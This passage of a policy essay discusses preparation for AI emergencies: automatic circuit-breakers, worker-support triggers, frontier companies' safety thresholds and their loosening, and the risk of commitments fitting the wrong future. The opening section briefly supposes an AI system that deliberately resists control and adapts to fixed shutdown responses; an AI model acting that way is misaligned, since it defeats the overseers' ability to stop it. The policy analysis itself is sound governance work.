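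#### Circuit-breakers

Some AI emergencies could unfold too fast for officials to meet before responding. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting in a harmful spiral, from cases where a system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For a system that resists, he prefers a planned series of increasingly strong measures that officials authorise one at a time, because the system can adapt to a fixed response.

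Cost is another reason to automate only the milder measures. An automatic halt is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is genuine, multiplied by the harm the halt would prevent, exceeds the cost of halting. If stopping one company's agents would cost $10 million and could prevent $5 billion of harm, it is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 500 is genuine. If cutting off a national network would cost $50 billion and could prevent $500 billion of harm, more than one alarm in ten must be genuine.

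Gruetzemacher also wants governments to ensure that food, medicine and power supplies can survive a shutdown. Officials who know the damage would be bearable are more likely to order one in time. This is one of the few proposals that directly address leaders' reluctance to take unwelcome action.

Triggers can also cause the event they guard against. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators suspended the rule after it shut the market twice in four days.

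#### Support for displaced workers

Sarma and colleagues think support for workers can wait for evidence of job losses, whereas security measures should be based on what AI systems can do. But the support has to be prepared beforehand, because it can take years to pass the laws needed to fund higher unemployment pay, expand retraining and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. They add that if AI automated much office work quickly, retraining might not be enough, because new jobs might not appear in time.

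The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically, but the trigger suits a recession better than it suits AI. Unemployed people in a state get extra weeks when the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers who are claiming benefits, is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average at the same time in the previous two years. Suppose the rate jumps from 2% to 6% and stays there. By the third year the two-year average is also 6%, so the rate would have to reach 7.2%, and the extra weeks stop even though unemployment has not fallen. Congress let states use a longer comparison period after the 2008 crisis for this reason. The scheme would fail in the same way if AI displaced people permanently.

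### Companies' own thresholds

Frontier AI companies have written triggers into their safety frameworks. They promise to add protections or stop if a model gains a specified ability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse found many of these promises vague. Anthropic had not defined its next threshold, although it expected to reach it within two years. xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response.

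The companies also differed in how often they promised to test. OpenAI promised to test with every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, Anthropic with every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind with every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, OpenAI would test about every three and a half months and Google DeepMind about every nine.

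Some triggers worked in cases where the company could still sell its model. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, and OpenAI did much the same for an agent that July.

Companies have also loosened their promises as their models came closer to triggering them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that about a week before Anthropic announced those stricter protections, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some of its own staff. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Anthropic's 2026 framework, which dropped the company's promise to halt, makes any slowdown depend on what rivals can be shown to be doing, according to Mengesha and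 colleagues.

The companies kept the promises that required filters and monitoring but weakened the one that could have required a halt. This looks more like a response to cost and competition than a failure to imagine the danger. They may also have learned that some early rules were badly drafted. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited a crossed threshold when it paused work in 2026.

If every company will slow down only when its rivals do, none will go first unless someone can check that the others are slowing down too. Mengesha and colleagues note that the published thresholds differ so much that outsiders can't compare them, and they want governments to verify and enforce them. California has taken a smaller step with a law that took effect in January 2026. The largest developers can still weaken their promises, but they must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to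 their frameworks.

### What if the commitment fits the wrong future?

Any early commitment might prepare an institution for a future that never comes, as Britain's influenza strategy and OFHEO's stress test did. Mengesha and colleagues add that scenarios American officials wrote in the mid-2000s kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

The objection applies much more strongly to committing to a specific response in advance than to committing money. BRIC could pay for flood walls or fire protection, whichever a community needed, and Fonden didn't depend on guessing where the next storm would land. General preparation usually achieves less per dollar than the right specialised kind. Suppose a specialised plan averts $10 of harm per dollar if planners have guessed the right scenario and nothing otherwise, while a general one averts $5 either way.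 The specialised plan is better only if planners are right more than half the time. They would struggle to be right that often about AI, because experts disagree so widely.

Regular revision would help, but it gives leaders another chance to remove what they dislike. Rules could guard against this by letting a stricter threshold take effect at once and a looser one only after, say, a year. A company could then correct a mistake, but it couldn't relax a threshold just before its own model reached it.

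Some preparation requires no advance commitment. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, officials could draft the rules now and adapt them to whatever crisis arrives, as British officials did with their draft influenza legislation.
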